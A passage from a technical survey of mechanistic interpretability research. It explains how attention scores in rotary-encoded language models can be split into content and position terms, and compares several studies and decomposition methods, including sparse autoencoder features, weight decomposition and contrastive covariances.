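For example, a head could have two planes, a fast one that turns 90 degrees per token and a slow one that turns 1 degree. In the fast plane, all tokens have the same query and the same key before rotation. The product of their lengths is 3, and the query starts a quarter turn behind the key. The query turns further at later positions, so it lines up with a key exactly one position back. In the slow plane, matching tokens score 1 at distance zero, and nonmatching tokens score 0.

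In the three-position example from the first-layer split, the query at position 3 matches the tokens at positions 1 and 3. Here the fast plane gives the keys scores of (0, 3, 0), and the slow plane gives them almost exactly (1, 0, 1). The attention weights are again about (0.11, 0.79, 0.11). In this head, the fast plane acts as the position–position term, and the slow plane acts as the token–token term.

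This works only because every token has the same vectors in the fast plane. The table shows what happens if a token's fast-plane key is shorter or points in a different direction.

| Key | Distance 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast plane, usual key | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Fast plane, key half as long | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Fast plane, key turned a further 90 degrees | −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
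| Slow plane, matching token | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1 |

The shorter key weakens the preference for the previous position. The turned key receives its highest score from two positions later instead of one, so the token's content has changed the preferred distance, which GPT-2's absolute mixed terms can't do. The slow plane's contribution depends on position as well as content, because a match 180 positions back lowers the score.

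Turning off the rotation gives every key the score it would have at distance zero, which doesn't isolate the content. In the fast plane, that score is 0 for the usual key and −3 for the turned one. Still, the experiment can show what position does in a particular circuit. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) studied a protein model in which a small circuit predicts methionine, the amino acid that usually begins a protein. Without rotation, the isolated circuit still predicted methionine at the first position but also predicted it everywhere else, so the rotation's role was to suppress the prediction at later positions.

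### Averaging the queries and keys

The closest counterpart to centring GPT-2's embeddings is to centre the queries and keys before rotation. Write each query as an average q̄ plus a deviation q′, and each key as k̄ plus k′. The score then has four parts:

| Part | What it depends on | Closest relative term |
|---|---|---|
| q̄ with k̄ | distance alone | position–position |
| q′ with k̄ | the query's content and distance | token–position |
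| q̄ with k′ | the key's content and distance | position–token |
| q′ with k′ | both contents and distance | token–token |

The two middle parts have the same form as DeBERTa's mixed terms, but with a rotated average key or query in place of a learned distance vector. The last part still changes with distance, unlike an ordinary token–token term.

This expansion is exact. Treating its first part as the head's positional score and everything else as content is an approximation, and it requires the queries and keys to cluster around nonzero averages that don't change with position in the text.

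*TriAttention* (2026), a paper on saving memory in long texts, tested this on Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 attention heads. It measured concentration as the length of the average vector divided by the vectors' average length, which is 1 if all the vectors are the same and 0 if they cancel out. About 90 percent of heads scored above 0.95. The mean score was between 0.977 and 0.980 on mathematics, code and chat, so it depended little on the kind of text.

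To see how well the averages predict real scores, the study computed each head's distance curve from calibration data and compared it with the scores in a text of about 10,000 tokens, at distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The correlation was 0.72 for the first head of the first layer. Across all heads, it averaged above 0.5 in each of three models, from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

Distance alone therefore predicts a good deal, but much less than one might expect from a concentration of 0.98. A correlation of 0.72 corresponds to about half of the variance, and 0.5 to a quarter. If all queries have the same length, a concentration of 0.98 still allows deviations about a fifth as long as the query. These deviations can matter a lot, because the softmax cancels out any part of the score that is the same for all keys.

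*TriAttention* uses more than distance to decide which keys a model can discard. It combines the average query with each actual key, and adds a measure of vector length for heads whose queries are less concentrated. On AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B solved 32.9 percent with this method and 17.5 percent with an earlier method, R-KV, at the same memory budget. It solved 40.8 percent when it kept all keys. This supports using an average query, but the calculation still included the keys' content.

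The assumption holds best in heads that attend a fixed distance back. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied such heads in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. Before rotation, each head's queries point in nearly the same direction for every token, and so do its keys. The rotation therefore causes almost all the variation in scores. The patterns persisted on randomly generated prompts, which supports this explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B, some of these heads attend 0, 1 or 2 positions back, and others attend more than 500 positions back.

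Cheng and colleagues trace the shared direction to the token embeddings, which lie roughly on a cone. W_Q and W_K project the embeddings onto the cone's main axis, leaving little difference between tokens. Each head therefore rotates nearly the same vector for every token, even though the model has no position embedding to supply one.

Averages can also hide a head's use of position. If half the tokens in the two-plane example had the usual fast-plane key and half had the turned one, the average curve would be −1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5 at distances 0 to 3. It would peak equally at distances 1 and 2, although no individual token's curve does. The concentration of the keys in that plane would be only 0.71, which would at least indicate that the average may be misleading.

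In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer rotary model with one head per layer. In one task, a number in the text specifies how many positions to go back. They proved that a single rotary plane can do this for inputs up to any chosen length. In their construction, all keys point the same way, and each number's query has its own angle, so that rotation aligns it with the key at the right distance. The queries and keys were arranged similarly in the plane that contributed most to attention in layer 1 of the trained model.

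Averaging over all these queries would mix the different distances together. Yet such a head is positional by the rearrangement test from their earlier work, because its attention stays in place when the other tokens move. A head that is positional in this sense can still prefer different distances depending on the query's content.

### Sorting the planes by frequency

Another substitute is to treat the fast planes as position and the slow ones as content. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) examined this idea in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* Each head has 128 planes, the fastest turning one radian per token and the slowest about 1/10,000 of a radian. Over 1,000 tokens, the slowest plane turns about a tenth of a radian, so a query and key that start aligned in that plane keep about 99.5 percent of their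 score in it.

Barbero and colleagues ran the model on ten Shakespeare quotations and measured the average length of the queries and keys in each plane. Most of the length was in the slow planes. In the first layer, heads 5 and 8 made unusually heavy use of the fastest planes. Both have positional attention patterns, with head 5 attending to the current token and head 8 to the previous one. Other positional heads in the model also relied on fast planes, and the results for Llama 3.1 8B were consistent.

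They also proved that a rotary head can attend to the previous token as precisely as desired, up to a chosen text length. The construction gives every position the same key, and a query equal to that key rotated back by one step in every plane. Larger vectors make the attention sharper. A first-layer head can therefore find the previous token directly, whereas GPT-2 small's known previous-token heads begin in the third layer. Gemma's positional heads seem to have learned something very similar to this construction.

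The lengths don't measure how much each plane affects the attention weights. The product of the query's and key's lengths is only an upper bound on a plane's score, since vectors at right angles score zero. A slow plane can also add nearly the same high score to every key, which the softmax then cancels. This could plausibly happen in heads whose queries and keys all point in nearly the same direction. The fast planes of heads 5 and 8 are more convincing evidence, because those heads have attention patterns that require fast planes.

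One of Gemma's heads uses both kinds of plane. The head attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, as at the "m" of "I'm", and otherwise attends to the start-of-text marker. Barbero and colleagues found that it uses fast planes to detect an apostrophe exactly one position back. They believe a slow band handles the default attention to the start marker. The fast planes must also respond to content, since they pick out apostrophes rather than any previous token.

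To test whether slow planes need their rotation, Barbero and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch with some planes unrotated. The table gives perplexity on held-out text from two datasets.

| Planes that rotate | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |

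The model doesn't need rotation in its slowest planes, at least with the 8,000-token context used here. But leaving the fastest quarter of the planes unrotated also made little difference, and lowered perplexity slightly on Wiki. Other planes can apparently compensate for much of the missing rotation when the model is trained without it. As with TUPE's removal of the mixed terms, this doesn't show which parts a trained head was using.

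Context length also affects which planes count as slow. Barbero and colleagues prove that, with only one rotating plane, no head can reliably attend to a target token in a long enough text, because the rotation eventually disrupts the match. They think this is why slowing the slowest rotation to about 1/500,000 of a radian per token helped Llama 3.

### Keeping content out of the angle

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues change the model so that content affects only the size of each wave. In their scheme, PoPE (Polar Coordinate Position Embedding), every coordinate of a query or key becomes a separate length, and position alone sets its angle. The function softplus, ln(1 + e^x), makes the lengths positive. The score is

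score(i, j) = sum over c of μ_c(q_i) μ_c(k_j) cos(ω_c (j − i) + δ_c)

where μ_c is the length from coordinate c and δ_c is a learned constant. In the rotary formula, the difference between the query's and key's angles took the place of δ_c. Content can no longer shift an individual wave along the text.

This is still a product of content and distance, so it doesn't restore a separate position–position term. A head's overall distance preference can also depend on content. If one token has most of its length in a wave that peaks one position back and another has most of its length in a wave that peaks three back, the head's preferred distance differs between the two tokens.

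Gopalakrishnan and colleagues compared PoPE with rotary encoding on a task that requires both token and position information. Given a string of letters, a source letter and an offset, the model must output the letter at that offset from the source, such as the letter three places to the left of "z". The rotary model averaged 11.16 percent accuracy over three training runs, and the PoPE model averaged 94.82 percent.

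On OpenWebText, the advantage was much smaller. Perplexity fell from 21.55 to 21.33 in a model with 124 million parameters, and from 15.85 to 15.45 in one with 774 million. It is unclear whether separating "what" from "where" caused this gain. Replacing softplus with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, gave the smaller model a perplexity of 21.55, the same as with rotary encoding. ReLU also prevents content from changing the angle, so the separation alone can't account for the improvement.

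The large difference on the letter task shows that rotary encoding can make some combinations of content and position hard to learn. But Urrutia and colleagues' model used the same dependence of angle on content to go back a specified number of positions.

### One matrix for all positions

Gabriel Franco's approach keeps the rotary model as it is and moves the rotation into the vectors on either side of W_QK. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, his explanation of the method, replaces the residual-stream vectors with

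x̃_i = W_Q^+ R_i W_Q x_i and x̃_j = W_K^+ R_j W_K x_j

Here R_i and R_j are the rotations for the two positions, and the plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which undoes a matrix as far as possible. If W_Q has full rank, multiplying x̃_i by it gives exactly the rotated query R_i W_Q x_i. The same holds for the key, so the score is

score(i, j) = x̃_i^T W_QK x̃_j

with one W_QK for all positions. A query bias b_Q becomes an offset W_Q^+ b_Q to the input vector, and a key bias works the same way. One can therefore treat GPT-2's biases and a rotary model's rotations with the same formula.

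The pseudoinverse could magnify small errors if a matrix almost lost rank. A matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretching factor, measures this risk. It was below 1,000, and usually much lower, for the query and key matrices of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) uses this form to trace which earlier components cause a head to attend to a particular token. Because the transformation is linear, the score still expands into terms for pairs of components, but each term contains the rotation. The method separates contributions by the components they came from, but it doesn't separate content from position.

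They also use singular value decomposition to break W_QK into a sum of simple terms, each matching one pair of directions. The total score depends only on the distance between the tokens, but each pair's share of it can depend on their absolute positions. For example, take a single plane where W_Q is the identity and W_K doubles the first coordinate. If the finished query and key both point along the first axis, the first pair accounts for the whole score. If both tokens are moved later in the text by enough to rotate the query and key a quarter turn, the score is the same, but the second pair accounts for all of it.

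This matters when comparing attention across positions, because the same match may appear to use a different direction. It isn't a problem when tracing one head's attention in one prompt, where the positions are fixed.

### Rotated against unrotated coordinates

If a head rotates only some of its coordinates, its score is exactly the sum of a rotated part and an unrotated part. Ji and colleagues used this to study head L14H1 in Pythia-1B on strings of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to identify the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. L14H1 helps by attending to that bracket, though far from reliably.

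They recomputed the head's attention from each group of coordinates and checked how often the matching opener received the most attention. They used 256 strings with four types of bracket and averaged the results, giving equal weight to each distance between matching brackets from 2 to 24.

| Coordinates used | Matching opener receives the most attention |
|---|---|
| All 256 | 17.57% |
| 192 unrotated | 15.27% |
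| 64 rotated | 0.041% |

The unrotated coordinates account for most of the head's success. The rotated coordinates alone do far worse than chance, since picking a visible token at random from a window of 80 tokens would succeed at least 1.25 percent of the time. They must consistently favour other positions, possibly one closer to the query than any tested distance. Yet adding them to the unrotated coordinates raises the success rate by 2.3 points, so they help to choose between keys that the unrotated coordinates score similarly.

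The second test changed the content of the key but not its position. Ji and colleagues replaced the matching opener's key with one from another string that had a different type of opener at the same position, so both keys had the same rotation. Over 6,212 of these swaps, average attention to that position fell by about two thirds, from 0.1833 to 0.0632.

The swap shows that attention depends on what the key contains. It doesn't show that bracket type is the reason, because the donor string could also differ in how deeply the brackets were nested or in what came before. It also doesn't rule out a role for position, which was the same in both keys.

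Unrotated coordinates can carry position information, because the causal mask lets earlier layers write it into the residual stream, as seen in Llama 2's position parts. Ji and colleagues found position information in Pythia-1B too. They averaged residual-stream vectors by position and kept 32 directions from the result. In strings with two bracket types, a linear probe on layer 2 could estimate the distance to the most recent unmatched opener with an R² of 0.684, compared with 0.034 before training. L14H1 could use such signals without any rotation, so the 15.27 percent may not come from content alone.

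Multi-head latent attention has the same difficulty, since earlier layers could pass position information into its unrotated path. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) probed the compressed content vector, which has 128 numbers, for this information and concluded that the model discards position there. But the probes at layer 12 showed large gaps for token identity and the next token as well as for position. The vector therefore seems to lose several kinds of detailed information, so the result is weaker evidence for a clean division between content and position.

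When a text repeats a single token, with no special marker at the start, the residual stream contains no position information, because a rotary model adds no position embeddings. Any difference in scores must then come from the rotation.

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that, except in degenerate cases, a rotary head attends unevenly even when all its inputs are identical. The head's attention weights on such inputs are exactly its positional kernel for the repeated token. But a different token can give a different kernel, and in later layers the hidden states of a text that repeats one word may be quite unlike those of ordinary prose.

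## Can scores be split into learned features instead?

In GPT-2's later layers, the content part of a hidden state includes copied tokens, the topic of the text and everything else the model has computed. A single content term can't show which of these made a head attend to a word. Many researchers therefore describe the hidden state with thousands of learned features and write the score as a sum over pairs of features.

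A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few directions for each vector. Researchers call these directions features and label them by reading the texts that activate them.

Write a_f(i) for the strength of feature f at position i, d_f for its direction, b for a constant vector in every reconstruction, and r_i for the error, the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Then

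x_i = sum over f of a_f(i) d_f + b + r_i

and the score contains one term for each pair of features f and g:

a_f(i) × a_g(j) × d_f^T W_QK d_g

The strengths depend on the text, while the last factor depends only on weights. The bias and error parts multiply out in the same way. If we ignore LayerNorm, a term with b affects the attention weights only if b is on the query side, and the same is true of GPT-2's biases.

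The token–position split in GPT-2's first layer is a special case in which each vector has exactly two active features, its token and its position, and the error is zero.

### Feature pairs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call this expansion QK attribution and apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the company Anthropic. In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". The heads that attend from the second "Mary" to "Sue" get their scores from several independent matches:

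- A "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key.
- A feature for the name of an aunt or uncle, active on both sides, matches itself.
- The query's bias matches general name features in the key, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query.

The cross pairs, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature, contribute little. A single content–content term would merge all these matches into one number.

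To test a similar explanation, Kamath and colleagues used a text in which the model repeats "Sally" after "Aunt". They removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key at "Sally", but only when computing the scores of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to edit roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate for the edit. This is good evidence that the feature matters to the edited heads as a group, but not that any one of them is essential.

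The terms add up to the full score only when the error terms are included, and Kamath and colleagues don't report how much of a typical score comes from error terms. Suppose that, after scaling, the key at "Sue" scores 5 higher than another key, and feature pairs account for 2 of that difference. The feature pairs alone would make the attention weight on "Sue" about 7 times the weight on the other key, while the actual ratio is about 150.

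Error terms also hide earlier steps in the computation. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the model attends to the correct option because "correct answer" features are active there. Kamath and colleagues could not trace how the model computes those features, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

### Where position goes

In these examples, the features combine position with content. The feature "token after 'Mary'" records that the previous token was "Mary", so an earlier head must have selected that token, either by its position or in some other way.

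The heads that carry "Aunt" forward to "Sally" look like previous-token heads, but the feature pairs that explain most of their scores concern content. A feature for first names in the query matches a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. Neither feature requires the title to come immediately before the name, so in a text with "Aunt Sally" and "Uncle Bob", the query at "Bob" would match both titles. Kamath and colleagues expect position to matter in such cases but leave the question to future work.

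Learned features can also represent position. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Gurnee and coworkers on how a model determines when to start a new line. Gurnee and coworkers trained probes for the line width and the number of characters so far in the line, and found that the two features interact in attention scores. The character count is a position within a line, which averages over absolute positions would miss. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a feature that is active when the previous token is an adjective. In that case, positional features would determine the attention score, and semantic features would determine what the head copies.

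In a rotary model, the rotation also gives each feature pair a different value at each distance. The error term contains only what the autoencoder missed in the residual stream, so it doesn't include this effect. Kamath and colleagues say in a footnote that their method extends to rotary encoding, but they develop the method only for ordinary attention.

### Dividing the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, include the rotation in their expansion, and their results bear more directly on position. They divide the weight matrices rather than the residual stream. Their model is a small rotary transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. They train a decomposition that writes W_Q and W_K as sums of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction v from the residual stream and writes one direction u into a head's queries or keys.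 For a query piece c and a key piece c′, the contribution to the score is

(v_c · x_i) × (u_c^T R_(j−i) u_c′) × (v_c′ · x_j)

The outer factors depend on what the two vectors contain, and the middle factor depends only on distance. If both outer factors are nearly constant, the pair works like a position–position term.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair close to this in the second layer. The model needs the query piece on 96.7 percent of tokens and the key piece on 99.8 percent. The interaction between the two pieces is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. This pattern appears in several heads, including the main previous-token head, which gives the previous token about 60 percent of its attention on average.

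Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. Removing the query piece also removes its interactions with all other key pieces, but deleting only this pair's contribution to the scores had the same effect on example prompts. The pair may still respond somewhat to content, since a piece can be needed almost everywhere but vary in strength.

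The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that is active on punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the". The model needs this key piece on 16 percent of tokens, and the interaction tends to be strongest at longer distances. This interaction resembles DeBERTa's position–token term because it hardly depends on the query's content. A learned expansion can therefore recover approximate versions of the old categories, at least in a small rotary model.

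### Comparing matching and non-matching keys

Lee and colleagues' contrastive covariance method needs no dictionary. The researcher chooses a property and collects many queries, each with some keys that match it in this property and others that don't. For every query q and key k, the method forms the matrix q k^T, averages the matrices within each group, and subtracts:

ΔC = average of q k^T for matching keys − average of q k^T for non-matching keys

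Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out. For example, let a query be (s, t), where s and t are each 1 or −1 at random. The matching key is (s, u) and the non-matching key is (−s, u), where u is also 1 or −1 and independent of s. The averages are

| | Matching keys | Non-matching keys | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First query and first key coordinate | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Second query and second key coordinate | c | c | 0 |
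| Either mixed pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

where c is the average of t × u. Even if t and u are strongly related, their contribution disappears. ΔC has rank 1 and picks out the first coordinate on both sides.

In general, singular value decomposition of ΔC gives its rank and the directions that carry the property in queries and in keys. Projecting a query onto the query directions splits each score into a part due to the property and a remainder.

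Lee and colleagues first tested this on single attention heads that had to find an item by two hidden properties. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each property as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. Swapping two keys' coordinates in the recovered directions moved all the attention from one key to the other. When the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in overlapping directions and the method recovered the wrong number of dimensions.

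They then studied two rotary models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some heads in these models attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. In Llama, fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each gave a ΔC of rank 1. The design of the test may explain this simple result. All queries for the "fruits" matrix ask for fruit, and if their remaining variation is unrelated to that of the keys, then

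ΔC = (average query) × (average fruit key − average other key)^T

which has rank 1 however complicated the category is. The interventions are stronger evidence. Exchanging the keys' coordinates in the five category directions moved much of the attention to an item from another category, far more than exchanging five random directions did. Some attention stayed behind, so these heads also use other information.

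A second experiment deals more directly with position. The prompts listed nine objects and their boxes, such as "the jam is in box Z", and asked which box held a particular object. Lee and colleagues separated the object's place in the list from its identity. In Llama, place usually took up 2 or 3 dimensions and identity 9 or 10. Exchanging both between keys moved most of the attention, more than exchanging either alone. In the example they plot, place and identity together leave part of the scores unexplained.

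These prompts hardly separate a box's place in the list from its token position. Every statement has the same form, so the third box is probably at about the same token position each time. Varying the length of the opening or of individual statements would help separate the two. Lee and colleagues also don't test what the rotation contributes, and they don't try defining matching keys by their distance from the query instead.

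### Removing most of the attention

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model to make it easier to analyse. They add an on-off gate to every attention weight, then continue training to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near a set target. In GPT-2, 0.22 percent of the connections between positions stay open, and the loss rises from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, a larger open model, 0.44 percent stay open.

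One result seems to concern position, but token matching could also explain it. When GPT-2 had to repeat a string of letters, 9 heads in the sparse model accounted for 90 percent of its tendency to predict the right letter, compared with 61 heads in the original. Each of the 9 heads attends a fixed distance back. The prompt repeats the string in the same order, so each letter's earlier copy is also a fixed distance back, and a head that matches tokens would produce the same pattern as one that uses position. Repeating the letters in an irregular order would distinguish the two explanations.

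Draye and colleagues count heads and connections in their circuits but don't divide the scores into token and position terms. Feature analysis has fewer scores to explain in the sparse GPT-2. Accounting for 90 percent of one feature's influence on another takes 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs than in the original model. But each remaining score has as many terms as before, and the sparse model's heads may work differently from the original's.

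### Cost and what the weights can confirm

| Method | Data it needs | Terms in one score | What the weights alone give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token–position split, first layer of GPT-2 | none | 6 | every term |
| Sparse autoencoder features | many texts for training, then the text under study | one per pair of active features, plus bias and error terms | the strength of each possible pair |
| Pieces of W_Q and W_K | many texts for training | one per pair of pieces | each pair's distance curve, apart from its sign |
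| Contrastive covariance | matched examples, about 2,000 to 3,000 prompts in Lee and colleagues' tests | one per chosen property, plus a remainder | nothing on its own |

For autoencoders, the last column assumes that someone has already trained the dictionary. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used existing dictionaries to compute the scores of all feature pairs in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 without running the models. With 16,384 features, there are about 268 million pairs for each head, and with 32,768 there are about a billion. A particular score involves far fewer pairs, such as 2,500 if 50 features are active at each of the two positions.

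Liu and Deng then ran the models to check whether these tables predict real attention. They used the weights to select features that should concentrate a head's attention on a few others. Removing such a feature typically changed the head's attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature active at the same position. The tables are therefore useful for finding features that affect attention. But the formula behind them leaves out the rotation, although both model families use rotary encoding. It gives the score a feature pair would have at distance zero, so the tables can't show whether the pair favours nearby keys.

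The terms also depend on the dictionary. If a larger dictionary replaces one feature with two that each supply half of the same vector, each new feature gets half the old score with any key, although the total is unchanged. Liu and Deng suggest this as one reason why only 9.75 percent of Llama's features met their criterion for focused queries, compared with 53.82 percent in Gemma-2-9B. Centring the embeddings resolves a similar ambiguity in the token–position split, but dictionaries have no equally simple remedy.

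Another option is to use the singular vectors of a head's own weights as the directions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) finds that these vectors come to align with features during training in a toy model, so a large score can come from only a few directions. Using them avoids training a dictionary and limits a GPT-2 small head to 64 directions on each side. One still has to examine the vectors the head reads to learn whether a direction carries position, content or both.
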